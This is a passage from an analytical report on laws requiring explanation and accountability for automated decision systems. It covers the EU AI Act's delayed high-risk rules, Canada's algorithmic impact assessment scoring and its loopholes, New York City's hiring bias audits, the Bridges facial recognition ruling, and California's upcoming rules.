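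Sovrano and colleagues checked whether the ranking depended on how strictly they had read each requirement. They varied those weights by up to 0.2, and the order did not change. But they kept the three qualities equally important throughout. A rejected applicant might care more about a short answer than a specialist would, and counting brevity twice puts Anchors first:

| Method | Faithfulness | Robustness | Brevity | Score for Article 86 | Score if brevity counts twice |
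|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.75 |
| Anchors | 0.70 | 0.33 | 1.00 | 0.68 | 0.76 |
| RuleSHAP | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.67 | 0.65 |
| DiCE | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.67 | 0.70 |
| LIME | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.45 |

The ratings are judgements that only make sense relative to the other methods in the study. The researchers did not test the methods on a working system or on people who had received a decision, and they warn that a high score does not prove legal compliance. SHAP's top mark for faithfulness applies only when its values are calculated exactly, and software often estimates them.

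The ranking is most useful to a provider choosing what to build into a tool. It is less useful for Article 86, because all ten methods describe the model. The applicant could learn about the 12 points from SHAP, but not that the recruiter never opened the file. An employer that sent only the top-ranked method's output would therefore omit the software's role in the decision, which is half of what the article requires. In *Another View on Article 22 GDPR*, Mike (2026) similarly concludes that explanation methods are necessary under the GDPR but insufficient without real human oversight and a right to challenge the decision.

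### What applies in December 2026

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, contains the amendments and took effect on 27 July. For Annex III systems, it postpones the start of Articles 6 to 27, except the Commission's duty to publish guidelines, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The duties on technical documentation, instructions for use, oversight, notice and impact assessment are all in those articles, so they do not yet bind any provider or employer.

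Articles 49 and 86 are in other parts of the Act, where the general starting date of 2 August 2026 still applies. Guides written before the amendments, such as the Sozialministerium's *Enlightenment 4.0 Consumer manual* (2025), gave that date for the right to an explanation. It is doubtful whether the right has any effect today. The legislators listed what they were postponing and left out Article 86, which suggests that it does. But they did postpone Article 6, which makes Annex III systems high-risk. Without it, there may be no high-risk recruitment tools for Articles 49 and 86 to cover.

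The amended Article 111 also limits the right to an explanation. For a system already on the market before the high-risk rules start in December 2027, the Act applies to the provider and deployers only if the system's design changes significantly after that date. Those systems include every recruitment tool now in use, so an applicant rejected today would do better to rely on the GDPR.

Some related duties do apply. Transparency rules that took effect on 2 August 2026 require that people who deal directly with an AI system be able to find out that it is one, according to Reed Smith's *EU AI Act next level applies as of 2 August 2026*. This helps an applicant interviewed by a chatbot, but not one whose CV the software scores in the background. Employers also have to support their staff in learning about AI, whereas before the amendments they had to ensure that staff had sufficient knowledge.

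Other changes affect what people will be able to read after 2027:

- Small and medium-sized providers could already use a simplified form for technical documentation, and somewhat larger companies now can too.
- Deployers can reuse parts of their data protection assessment in the fundamental rights assessment.
- A provider that considers its Annex III system not to be high-risk must still register it, but no longer has to publish a summary of its reasons. Regulators can still ask for the full assessment.

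### Arguments about the delay

The European Parliament and Council justified the postponement by saying that the lack of technical standards and national regulators would raise the cost of complying. A provider that follows an official standard can presume that it meets the corresponding requirement. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, records that the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026, they had published one of the standards, on quality management. Clancy's *EU banks welcome high-risk systems breather from delay in AI act* (2026) reports that banks welcomed the extra time.

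This is a good reason to postpone the technical documentation, which a provider might otherwise write twice, but not the notice to applicants. The logistics firm doesn't need a European standard to tell applicants that software scores their CVs and that its recruiter opens only those that score 70 or more.

Some critics think the amendments do too little for companies. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" and argues that the Act still demands too much of high-risk systems, so the legislators have only bought time. BEUC has the opposite concern. In January 2026, during negotiations on the amendments, it argued that people cannot challenge unfair or mistaken decisions by obscure algorithms, and that companies using them may escape adequate scrutiny. On that view, each month of delay harms people like the rejected applicant.

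For some of them, the delay could last much longer than 16 months. The exemption for existing systems covers a whole product line once the provider has lawfully sold the first unit. A company that launches a recruitment tool in November 2027 can go on selling it to private employers for years without the documentation or instructions, as long as it doesn't significantly change the design. Tools intended for public authorities have to comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. Few products may stay exempt for long, because most software changes often. But the exemption gives providers a reason to delay redesigns, even those that would make a tool's scores easier to explain.

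## Canada's impact assessment: explanation by questionnaire

Canadian federal departments have had to publish impact assessments of their automated decision systems since April 2020, under the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*. The Treasury Board is the cabinet committee that sets rules for how the government runs itself. Public bodies in the EU will not have to write similar assessments, of the effects on fundamental rights, until December 2027. Before a Canadian department uses software to make or support decisions about people, it must complete a questionnaire, the Algorithmic Impact Assessment. The answers add up to a score that places the system at one of four levels, and the level determines much of what the department must explain, check and leave to a person.

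The directive covers both partly and fully automated decisions, including those about permits, benefits and entry to Canada, according to the Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*. It does not cover private companies. A federal bill to regulate their AI died in January 2025, and the government confirmed in June 2026 that it would not introduce a successor, according to *SCITUS*, a proposed compliance framework for Canadian organisations (Etemad, 2026).

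The Canadian government last amended the directive on 24 June 2025 to make systems more transparent, improve testing and hold senior officials more accountable, according to its *Progress on AI in government*. Departments had until 24 June 2026 to bring their existing systems into compliance, so the amended rules now apply to both old and new systems.

### Points for risk

The assistant deputy minister in charge of a programme, or another official the department names, is responsible for its assessment. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, dated May 2026, recommends a team that includes people who know the software, the data and the clients. The team answers the questions at the start of the design phase and again before launch, and publishes the second set of answers on the government's open data website. After that, the department has to review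 the answers on a schedule and whenever the system changes.

The 65 risk questions carry up to 169 points:

| Area | What the questions cover | Questions | Maximum points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project | Reasons for automating, vulnerable groups, legal authority | 10 | 22 |
| System | Capabilities, developer, responsible officials | 9 | 17 |
| Algorithm | Whether it can explain its outputs, whether it keeps learning | 9 | 15 |
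| Decision | The kind of decision it makes or supports | 1 | 8 |
| Impact | Effects on rights, health and finances, how long they last, whether they are reversible | 20 | 52 |
| Data | Personal information, security classification, accuracy and bias | 16 | 55 |

Questions about data can add more points than all the questions about effects on people. A system with the worst answers on both decision and impact gets 60 points for them, which is 36% of the total and only enough for level II. In practice, a system that harmful would get points in other areas too. But a department that runs a simple program on harmless-looking data could still cause serious damage while scoring modestly.

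The questionnaire's answers are only as reliable as the people who give them. Robodebt's designers told the Australian cabinet that no legislation was needed, and they could have written the same under "legal authority".

The guidance also tells departments to choose the lowest-scoring option when they don't know the answer to a question. This rewards ignorance on risk questions, because a department that has studied the effects on disabled people and found a problem gets more points than one that has never looked.

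### How safeguards lower the level

Another 41 questions, worth up to 77 points, ask about safeguards such as consultation, audit trails, privacy protection and ways to challenge a decision. If a department gets at least 80% of these points, the tool takes 15% off its risk score:

mitigation below 80%: current score = raw score

mitigation 80% or more: current score = raw score − 15%

Since 80% of 77 is 61.6, the department needs 62 mitigation points to get the reduction. A system with 95 of the 169 risk points scores 56%, which puts it at level III. It stays there with 61 mitigation points, but with 62 its score falls to 95 × 0.85 = 80.75, or 48%, which is level II. The Secretariat's wording could also mean a reduction of 15 percentage points, which would lower the score to 41%, also level II.

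The next table gives the main duties at each level in the directive's 2023 wording. The Secretariat's current guidance still lists peer review and human involvement among the requirements that increase with the level.

| | Level I (0–25%) | Level II (26–50%) | Level III (51–75%) | Level IV (76–100%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected impact | Little or none | Moderate | High | Very high |
| Notice | None | Plain-language notice in every channel people use | The same, plus published documentation about the system | As for level III |
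| Explanation | A general one, published for common results | One for each person refused | As for level II | As for level II |
| Peer review | None | At least one expert | At least one expert | At least two experts |
| Final decision | Software may make it | Software may make it | A person must make it | A person must make it |
| Staff training | None | Documentation | Documentation and courses | Recurring courses, with a check that staff completed them |
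| Approval | None | None | Head of the department | Treasury Board |

At level II, the department in the example can let the software make the final decision. It no longer needs its most senior official to approve the system, or a training course for the staff who use it. The system dropped to level II because of one extra mitigation point, which the department awarded itself. The Secretariat can ask for documents to support an answer, but the guidance only tells departments to be ready to provide them.

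A discount is reasonable in principle, because good safeguards make a risky system less dangerous. But it lets some safeguards replace others that serve a different purpose. Privacy protection and a good audit trail can earn the points that make a human decision optional, but they won't help a person whose unusual circumstances the software can't handle.

The discount also matters most for the riskiest systems. If it reduces the score by 15% of its value, systems with raw scores from 51% to 58% drop a level, as do those from 76% to 88%, about half the range of level IV. The systems that drop from level IV no longer need the Treasury Board's approval. In an earlier review, the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *3rd review of the Directive on Automated Decision Making*, officials left scoring, among other issues, for later.

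### Visitor visas

Canada's immigration department, Immigration, Refugees and Citizenship Canada (IRCC), uses software to sort visitor visa applications from abroad. The assessment of the software was released on 21 January 2022, according to the Open Government Portal. Three days later, IRCC (2022) announced that it would extend the software to all such applications. In *Is This Not Enough?*, Das, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) compared the assessment with what applicants write on Reddit about their experiences.

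According to the assessment, IRCC rated the system at level II. The software sorts applications by complexity and automatically approves the eligibility of some of them. An officer then checks whether anything else bars the person from Canada and makes the final decision. The software never refuses anyone. Officers do not see its analysis or the rules it uses, which should stop them from simply following it.

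The peer review, by the government's National Research Council, gives more technical detail. The model is a decision tree, which reaches its result through a series of simple tests. The reviewers suggested experimenting with more complex models, but IRCC kept the decision tree because it was easier to explain.

Neither document provides that explanation to an applicant. In the assessment, IRCC says the algorithm is not difficult to interpret, but gives little detail about the facts it uses, what makes an application complex or how the sorting affects the outcome. IRCC says it has documented its bias tests and its analysis of effects on different groups, but much of this material is not public. The form encourages short answers, since only nine of its 65 risk questions ask for a long one. The peer review dates from 2018, before the directive existed, and IRCC's accompanying page, *Algorithmic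 Impact Assessment*, acknowledges that the review does not cover everything in the directive.

IRCC rates the effect on people's rights and freedoms as "little to no impact", partly because the software only makes favourable decisions. But favourable decisions for some people can put others at a disadvantage. Suppose two applicants have equally good cases. The software approves the first applicant's eligibility and sends the second to an officer, who sometimes misjudges good applications. The second applicant faces a risk of error that the first mostly avoids, even though the software refused neither. To measure this effect, someone would have to give officers a sample of the automatically approved applications, without revealing the approvals, and count how many they refuse.

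The rating is also open to disagreement. Etemad illustrates the Canadian rules with an invented visa-sorting system and places it at level III. The two systems may differ, but under the 2023 duties the higher level would have required IRCC to publish documentation describing its system.

Das and colleagues collected 3,227 posts from five Reddit forums about Canadian immigration. A program grouped the posts into 42 topics. Three of these topics, with about 5% of the posts, were specifically about visitor visas. Many of these writers were trying to work out what officers wanted. One described a friend who needed a transit visa for a layover of about four hours and had declared 1,500 Canadian dollars for the stay. The refusal letter listed insufficient assets as a reason but gave no amount that would have been enough. Others compared waiting times. One had watched the official estimate rise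 from around 210 days to over 390, and another hoped her parents would get visas before her baby was due.

These posts are weak evidence about the software. There were only about 160 of them, people with quick approvals have less reason to write, and the writers could not tell whether the sorting had delayed them. An officer, not the software, refused the transit visa. The posts do show that applicants need information the assessment was not designed to give, such as how much money is enough and when they will get an answer. In the assessment, IRCC describes how it governs the model.

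### Insurance claims and a pay backlog

The public learns even less about a system at level I. The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* for software that handles employment insurance claims show a raw score of 30 and no reduction for safeguards. The software identifies claims where a recalculation would change nothing, according to the federal AI register entry quoted in *Bureaucratic Silences* (Das, Tessono and colleagues, 2026). The department's stated safeguard is that officers will do the recalculation if a client asks about their file.

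But level I requires no notice, so a client whose claim the software wrongly set aside may not know there was a calculation to ask about. Anyone who finds the published answers can learn about the safeguard, but the people who need it are unlikely to search a government data portal for an assessment of software they have never heard of. A sentence about it in the payment letter would be more useful to them.

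Some assessments describe systems that do not exist yet. Public Services and Procurement Canada (PSPC) completed one for an AI assistant that it hoped would help clear a backlog of cases about government employees' pay. PSPC's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment (AIA)* rates the system level II and lists the project as in the design phase. The answers at that stage are predictions about the system the department intends to build, and readers need the second assessment to find out whether the finished system matches them.

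Departments also write the summaries that introduce their assessments. GC HR and Pay's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment (AIA), Compensation Virtual Assistant (CVA)* (2026) presents another pay assistant as improving employees' experience and "reinforcing confidence in the pay system". That may turn out to be right, but it is an odd way to introduce a document about risk. A reader who stops there will learn what the department hopes the software will do and little about what could go wrong.

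### Counting systems and assessments

In November 2025, the government published its first register of AI systems. Outside groups had been requesting one since at least the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Phase 1 of Stakeholder Engagement on the 3rd Review of the DADM*. Das and colleagues counted 409 systems in 42 of the federal government's more than 200 organisations. About 39%, or roughly 160, were in use, and 44% were in development.

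Departments publish their impact assessments separately from the register. IRCC had published seven by December 2023, according to its answer to a parliamentary question, *CIMM* (2023).

A system can be on the register without an assessment and still comply with the rules. The directive applies only to systems in production that make or support an administrative decision about a client, and Das and colleagues found that 86% of the registered systems were for internal use. A chatbot that summarises documents for staff may not need an assessment, but an internal tool that highlights facts in a work permit file may well need one, because an officer relies on it to make a decision about the applicant. The fields that Das and colleagues list from the register do not include an impact level, so the public cannot easily tell which systems are missing a required assessment and which never needed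 one. IRCC's *Uses of technology across the department* is more helpful because its table of the department's models has a column for each model's assessment.

Das and colleagues also found that register entries seldom explain how staff learn to use a system, when they may depart from its output or how often that output is wrong. They conclude that registers like this risk offering "visibility without contestability". The government calls the register an early version and plans to improve it after consulting the public. Adding each system's impact level and a link to its assessment would be an easy improvement.

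Britain uses transparency records, which have no score. Under its Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, a public body describes what a tool does, how it works, who is responsible for it and what part staff play in the decision. The government made the records compulsory for central departments in February 2024, but the House of Commons Public Accounts Committee reported that only 33 had appeared by January 2025. The standard imposes no heavier duties for riskier tools, so a department gains nothing by understating a risk, but a frank record does not oblige it to test the tool or involve a person.

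### Who enforces the directive

The Treasury Board Secretariat maintains the questionnaire, helps departments answer it and oversees their compliance. Under the 2023 text of the directive, the Treasury Board could respond to a breach with any measure the Financial Administration Act allows. The Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024), a draft of the later amendments, left out the section on consequences, but this would not have affected the powers in the act.

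No sanction under the directive is publicly known. The parliamentary question that IRCC answered in 2023 also covered whether the department or anyone in it had been found in breach, and with what consequences. Such questions would have been unnecessary with open data on compliance, which stakeholders had requested during the third review.

In Bovens's terms, the Treasury Board is a forum that can question departments and impose consequences, but it belongs to the same government as the departments it oversees. Applicants, journalists and researchers can read the answers but can't demand better ones. The peer reviewer comes closest to an independent check, but the directive lets the department choose the reviewer, who may work for the government.

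### The case for assessments

Margot Kaminski and Gianclaudio Malgieri set out the most hopeful view in *Algorithmic Impact Assessments under the GDPR* (2021). European law already requires data protection impact assessments for risky processing. They argue that these assessments can connect individual rights with the supervision of whole systems, two kinds of regulation that people usually treat separately. An organisation that has studied its system properly has the material for explanations in several layers: a general one for the public, one for groups that the system affects in similar ways, and one for each person.

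For visitor visas, the general layer would describe the tests the software uses to sort applications. The group layer could report how often the software approves the eligibility of applicants from each country, and how long the others wait. An individual applicant would learn whether the software had approved their eligibility and, if not, which test had sent their file to an officer.

Canada has parts of this scheme. The assessment is a general explanation, and people refused at level II or above should receive an individual one. The group explanation is the weakest. IRCC says it has analysed effects on different groups, but it has kept much of the supporting material private. A group explanation could reveal slower decisions for one nationality. Publishing some details might help people disguise a weak application, but approval rates and waiting times by country would not help them much.

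To remedy poor assessments, Kaminski and Malgieri want organisations to consult the people affected, publish at least part of the result and keep revising the assessment while the system is in use. That would help with the visa assessment, where the main fault is missing information, but it would do less to stop a department from scoring itself favourably.

### Who shapes the answers

Andrew Selbst focuses on that problem in *An Institutional View of Algorithmic Impact Assessments* (2021). Selbst writes that assessments are meant to make developers consider harm early enough to prevent it and to produce documents that policymakers can learn from. Both purposes depend on information that only the developers have, so a regulator has to leave them some discretion. Selbst expects companies to use that discretion to protect their profits and limit their legal liability. The likely result is symbolic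 compliance, in which a firm adopts the forms a law requires without changing its conduct.

Government departments have backlogs, savings targets and ministers who dislike bad publicity, even though they do not seek profit. Canada's scoring gives them another reason to rate their own systems favourably, because a few more mitigation points can spare a department from having to seek senior approval. An official can add points without lying, by giving the department the benefit of the doubt when it is unclear whether a consultation was thorough enough to count.

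Selbst still supports assessments. He thinks they will be slow to prevent harm but can produce useful documents even when compliance is incomplete. He proposes fitting the requirements to the way developers already work, by asking for records when a project already pauses for review, and employing regulators who understand the industry. The visa assessment offers some support for this view. IRCC's answers were thin, but because it had to publish them, Das and colleagues could compare its claim of little impact with what applicants described.

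*Assembling Accountability* (2021), by Emanuel Moss, Elizabeth Anne Watkins and colleagues at the research institute Data & Society, argues that assessors construct impacts so that they can record and compare them, and that these impacts are only proxies for the harm people suffer. If an organisation chooses the impacts by itself, it can measure them accurately and still miss the harm.

The Canadian questionnaire asks how long the effects of a decision last and whether they are reversible, but a person can be harmed before any decision is made. For example, someone waiting for a visa may lose a job offer. IRCC could answer every question honestly without mentioning that harm.

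Moss, Watkins and colleagues want affected people to help decide which impacts count, and they want an outside forum to have the power to demand changes. This would cost more than a questionnaire. Visa applicants are also scattered around the world and can't vote in Canada, so somebody would have to represent them. IRCC did consult immigration lawyers, who know many applicants' problems, but in a consultation the department still decides what to do with the answers.

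The complaints departments already receive are a cheaper source of evidence. The 2024 draft would have required departments to record complaints, unexpected effects and cases in which staff overruled the software, and to correct any problems these revealed, but not to publish the records. If IRCC had to publish a summary of them with each revised assessment, readers could compare the harm it predicted with the harm people reported.

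## New York City's hiring audits: what was published and what was checked

Unlike Canadian departments, which score their own systems, employers in New York City must hire an outside auditor to test their recruitment software for bias, and must publish the results. The city passed this requirement, Local Law 144, in 2021, and it took effect in July 2023. According to *Null Compliance* (2024), a study of how employers responded, it was the first law anywhere to require bias audits of commercial software.

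An employer or employment agency may use a covered tool only if an independent auditor has tested it within the past year and a summary of the results is on the employer's website. The employer also has to tell candidates about the tool at least ten business days before using it, and list the qualifications and characteristics it assesses. Candidates can ask to be considered another way, but the employer doesn't have to agree unless another law requires it, for example for a disabled applicant. The law doesn't give rejected candidates a right to know why they were rejected.

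### Which tools the law covers

The law applies to software that uses machine learning, statistics or similar techniques to "substantially assist or replace" human judgement in hiring or promotion. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP), which enforces the law, defined that phrase narrowly. It covers only cases where the employer relies on the software's score or ranking alone, gives it more weight than any other single criterion, or uses it to overrule conclusions reached in other ways. An earlier version of the rule would have covered most hiring tools, according to NYSSCPA's *New York City's Law for Disclosure of AI in Hiring Falls Short* (2024).

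Suppose an employer ranks candidates by a total score that is 40% the software's score, 30% an interview and 30% references. The law covers the software because it has the largest weight. If the employer changes the weights to 35%, 35% and 30%, the software no longer outweighs the interview and the law stops applying, even though the model is the same and the same people might get the jobs. Candidates can't tell which weights the employer used, because the weights are in its internal hiring policy.

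New York City's law would cover the logistics firm from the EU example, because its recruiter opens only CVs that score 70 or more and rejects everyone else on the score alone.

### What the impact ratio measures

The auditor has to compare how the tool treats applicants by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two. The main figure is the impact ratio:

impact ratio = selection rate of a group ÷ selection rate of the most-selected group

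If 200 women and 200 men apply and the software selects 40 women and 60 men, the selection rates are 20% and 30%. The impact ratio for women is 20 ÷ 30, or 0.67.

Under the four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb in American discrimination law, a ratio below 0.8 suggests that a selection method may put a group at an unlawful disadvantage and deserves a closer look. To reach 0.8, women in the example would need a selection rate of 24%, which means selecting eight more women. But Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so under this law an employer can publish the 0.67 and keep using the tool. *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) points out that the law places no further duty on an employer that finds a disparity.

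A woman among the 160 the software rejected learns little about her own case from the ratio. At the men's rate, the software would have selected 20 more women, but the ratio doesn't show whether she would have been one of them or why the rates differ. The software might deduct points for career breaks, or the women who applied might have had less experience on average. Even a perfect ratio would not prove that her rejection was right, because software that chose applicants at random would also select men and women at about the same rate. The audit doesn't have to cover age or disability.

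Many tools give scores and leave the selection to the employer. For these, the city's rule compares the share of each group that scores above the median of the whole sample, not above the employer's cut-off. Suppose the median is 55 and half of the women and half of the men score above it, so the published ratio is 1.0. If the employer's cut-off is 70, and only 20% of the women but 30% of the men reach it, the ratio at the cut-off is 0.67, which the audit does not report. An employer can also base its audit on data pooled from several users of the same tool, as long as it contributes its own, so the published figures may mostly describe other companies' applicants.

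*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) finds that the rules leave other matters open, including how the auditor gets access to the algorithm and what evidence to collect. They don't specify whether the audit should cover the tool alone or the whole process in which the employer uses it. An audit of the tool alone tests the model, but it doesn't measure disparities that the wider decision system can produce through its cut-offs and recruiters.

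### Searching 391 employers' websites

*Null Compliance* reports a search by 155 Cornell University students, who looked for the audits and notices in October and November 2023 as if they were applying for jobs. The students had up to 30 minutes for each of 391 employers, a random sample drawn mostly from companies that had hired Cornell graduates. The researchers then checked the students' findings and asked employers to correct any mistakes.

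| | Employers | Published audits | Notices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advertising jobs in New York City | 267 | 14 | 12 |
| Not advertising jobs there at the time | 124 | 4 | 1 |
| Total | 391 | 18 | 13 |

Only 11 employers had published both documents, but the researchers could not show that any of the other 380 had broken the law. An employer without an audit might not use such software, might have decided that its software falls outside the definition, or might still be looking for an auditor. It might also have sent its notice by email, which the law allows. The students could not see such emails because they did not submit applications. Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' questions, 23 said the law did not apply to them.

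Outsiders can count the employers that comply but not those that don't, a situation the researchers call "null compliance". The 14 audits found among employers advertising in the city could mean a compliance rate of 5%, if all 267 used covered tools, or 100%, if only those 14 did. The sample also leans towards graduate jobs, and the search took place only a few months after the law took effect. At least 116 audits were public by early November 2024, but the compliance rate still can't be calculated without knowing how many employers use covered tools.

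The documents were hard to find, even for people trained to look for them. In unsuccessful searches, students clicked through 17 pages on average for a notice and 19 for an audit. Employers put the documents in footers, drop-down menus or lists of questions about careers, often among privacy notices and diversity statements. One employer published an audit with a long disclaimer, in which it argued that the law did not cover its tool. The researchers judged that none of the audits explained enough for a job seeker to decide whether to apply.

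Only nine of the 386 published impact ratios were below 0.8, the threshold set by the four-fifths rule. But in interviews for a 2024 companion study, Groves and colleagues heard from people in the auditing industry that many hiring tools, perhaps most, fail that rule. Several auditors had clients who paid for an audit of a covered tool and then declined to publish it. Another employer had taken down a report with ratios below 0.8 for two groups. The researchers did not learn why, and the employer may have stopped using the tool in New York.

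An employer with bad results has a financial reason to keep them private. Fines run from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day, so a single violation that lasts all year costs at most

$1,500 × 365 = $547,500

The law doesn't specify whether a violation means one tool, one vacancy or one applicant, so the maximum fine could be higher than it appears. A discrimination lawsuit can still cost an employer far more than a fine, and the published audit would be evidence for the plaintiff. Employers with good results have less to fear from publishing, which would produce the pattern the researchers found even if every auditor were honest.

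The city's rule also lets auditors leave a group out of the tables if it makes up less than 2% of the data, because percentages based on a few people are unreliable. Employers omitted 20% of the ratios for this reason, most of them for indigenous applicants. Omitting small groups is statistically sensible, but applicants from those groups get no figure.

### The state checks the city

New York State's Comptroller, Thomas DiNapoli, audited the city's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025, according to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. The state's auditors reviewed 32 companies that DCWP had also reviewed. RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026), a guide for employers, reports that the city found one case of non-compliance and the state found 17 potential cases that the city had missed.

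Some of the 17 potential violations may involve the same company, so they don't show that 53% of the companies broke the law. The state's auditors could call them only "potential" because the law's coverage depends on employers' internal practices, a problem the students also faced. But both reviews covered the same employers, so the difference between the city's one and the state's 17 is good evidence that the city was not looking closely.

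The audit, published in December 2025, called enforcement "ineffective" and criticised how the department handled complaints, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The department had particular trouble when employers neither disclosed their use of AI nor posted an audit, according to the Comptroller's announcement, reposted by 100 Percent Bronx (2025). DCI Consulting reports that the department agreed to adopt most of the 13 recommendations.

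Since then, the main change has been at the department. *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), a November alert from the law firm WilmerHale, describes a new commissioner, Sam Levine, who previously ran consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission. The department also has more money, more staff and a new research and analytics division, and WilmerHale advises companies to list the automated hiring tools they use. In 2024, *Null Compliance* had reported that Local Law 144 gave the department no power to investigate on its own initiative. WilmerHale notes that the commissioner can issue subpoenas, but in a passage mainly about consumer protection law. If the department can use that power on employers, it can ask for the hiring policies that the students never saw, which it could not get just by having more staff read websites.

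### How disclosure becomes paperwork

The Civil Rights Act of 1964 banned discrimination but didn't specify what employers had to do to comply. In *Working Law* (2016), the American sociologist Lauren Edelman describes how employers responded by creating equal opportunity offices, written policies and grievance procedures. Personnel managers and lawyers promoted these as the way to comply, whether or not they changed who got hired. Selbst expects impact assessments to produce the same symbolic compliance.

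Edelman's more surprising claim is that judges came to treat the existence of these structures as evidence of fair treatment, often without asking whether they worked. In 2011, Edelman and colleagues reported that this deference had grown over time, based on a study of 1,024 federal employment discrimination rulings from 1965 to 1999. The organisations that the law was meant to control had helped to define what it required.

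Michael Power, a British professor of accounting, describes a related problem in *The Audit Society* (1997). Checking an organisation's work is expensive and often requires expertise that auditors lack, so they check its internal controls instead. The organisation learns to produce records that are easy to audit. Such audits, which Power calls "rituals of verification", reassure the public but may leave the quality of the work unexamined.

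Local Law 144 fits these theories only in part. The bias audit measures an outcome, the impact ratio, rather than checking procedures as Power had in mind. His criticism applies better to the city's role. A department that looks for a report on a website is checking that an audit took place, and the report can pass that check whether the ratio is 0.67 or 1.0.

The employers Edelman described at least adopted symbolic measures. Under Local Law 144, an employer may not need even those, because it can decide that the law doesn't apply and publish nothing. Jacob Metcalf, a co-author of *Null Compliance*, told the Wall Street Journal that employers have "almost unlimited discretion" over this decision, according to NYSSCPA. Some discretion is unavoidable, since nobody can inspect every employer's hiring process in advance. But the city could require employers to declare which tools they use and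 why they consider any of them exempt, just as a tax authority can let people calculate their own tax but still require them to file a return.

Courts have also shown little sign yet of accepting these audits as proof of fairness. Employers seem to worry instead that plaintiffs will use the published ratios against them. That fear gives an employer with bad figures a reason to fix or abandon the tool, but also a reason not to publish. A safe harbour, meaning protection from liability for employers that publish, would encourage more of them to do so. But it would also bring back the danger Edelman describes, because the published audit would become a legal defence.

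Another weakness is that the employer chooses and pays the auditor. Auditors must have no financial stake in the employer, but one known for harsh reports may lose business. *Null Compliance* found no proof that auditors had falsified anything, but auditors hired this way have misreported pollution. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories normally hired their own environmental auditors, who tended to report emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were above it. In an experiment there, Duflo and colleagues (2013) assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. The auditors reported more truthfully and the factories polluted less. New York could adopt these measures without changing the impact ratio.

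Enforcement by complaint is poorly suited to this law. Applicants who never receive a notice have no reason to suspect that software rejected them, so an employer that ignores the law completely is less likely to attract a complaint than one that posts a defective notice. *Null Compliance* reports no known complaints to the department as of its publication. That would be expected whether many employers complied or very few did, so it is weaker evidence of compliance than it would be under most laws.

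Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) found that the law had led some employers to stop using the tools, even though the city was not enforcing it. *Null Compliance* describes a company that said it used such tools elsewhere but not for jobs in New York City. It is unclear whether candidates benefited, because recruiters can also be biased and no law makes employers publish impact ratios for their recruiters.

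### The facial recognition case

Documents of this kind can have consequences. Ed Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner in Cardiff, challenged South Wales Police over cameras that scanned the faces of passers-by and compared them with a watchlist. The Court of Appeal of England and Wales ruled in August 2020 that the police had used the technology unlawfully (*R (Bridges) v Chief Constable of South Wales Police*).

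The court gave three reasons. The rules left officers too much discretion over whom to put on a watchlist and where to use the cameras. The force's data protection impact assessment was deficient because it assumed that the rules adequately protected people's privacy, and so did not properly assess the risks to their rights or the measures needed to address them. The force had also not done enough to find out whether the software was biased by race or sex, as the public sector equality duty required. The manufacturer had kept details of the software's training data confidential. The court accepted that this might be commercially understandable, but the police could not meet their own legal duty by relying on a supplier that would not show them the evidence.

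The police had to show that they had looked into the risk of bias; Bridges did not have to prove that the software was biased or had misidentified him. A rejected candidate in New York has no equivalent claim under Local Law 144, since only the city can enforce it. The candidate can sue for discrimination, but would first have to find out that software was involved, whereas Bridges knew about the cameras because the police used them openly in public.

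British law set out what the assessment had to achieve, so a court could read it and find it inadequate. Local Law 144 instead requires a table of ratios, which can be complete and correct even when the tool disadvantages half the applicants.

The court would have ruled against the police even without the impact assessment, which failed largely because the rules behind it were defective. The case is therefore not a victory for impact assessments alone. The lower court had found the same assessment adequate in 2019. If the claimant had not appealed, the police would have kept that court's approval of their paperwork, much as Edelman would predict. The force has since resumed using the technology under revised policies.

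### California and Colorado from January 2027

The New York City Public Advocate's *Artificially Inevitable* (September 2026) described states and cities as working out their own approaches without broad national legislation. From 1 January 2027, two states will require explanations of decisions to individuals rather than published statistics about groups.

The California Privacy Protection Agency announced the final version of the state's rules in *California Finalizes Regulations to Strengthen Consumers' Privacy* (2025). They apply to larger companies and those that trade heavily in personal data, and cover only software that makes significant decisions without human involvement. According to *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026), human involvement requires a reviewer who knows how to interpret the output, analyses it together with other relevant information, and has the authority to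 change the decision. An employer can therefore avoid the rules by adding such a reviewer, but not by adding one who approves everything unread, as the Dutch court suspected Uber's reviewers of doing.

Before using the software, the company must explain what kinds of personal information affect the output and what part any human plays. Afterwards, a person can ask what the system was for, how it processed their information, what the output was and how the company used it. The rejected applicant at the logistics firm could learn that the software gave their CV a score of 64 and that nobody read the CV. Companies must also let people opt out of the software or appeal to a human reviewer. Hiring tools are exempt from this last requirement if they only assess ability to do the job and don't unlawfully discriminate. The employer will be the first to judge whether its tool qualifies.

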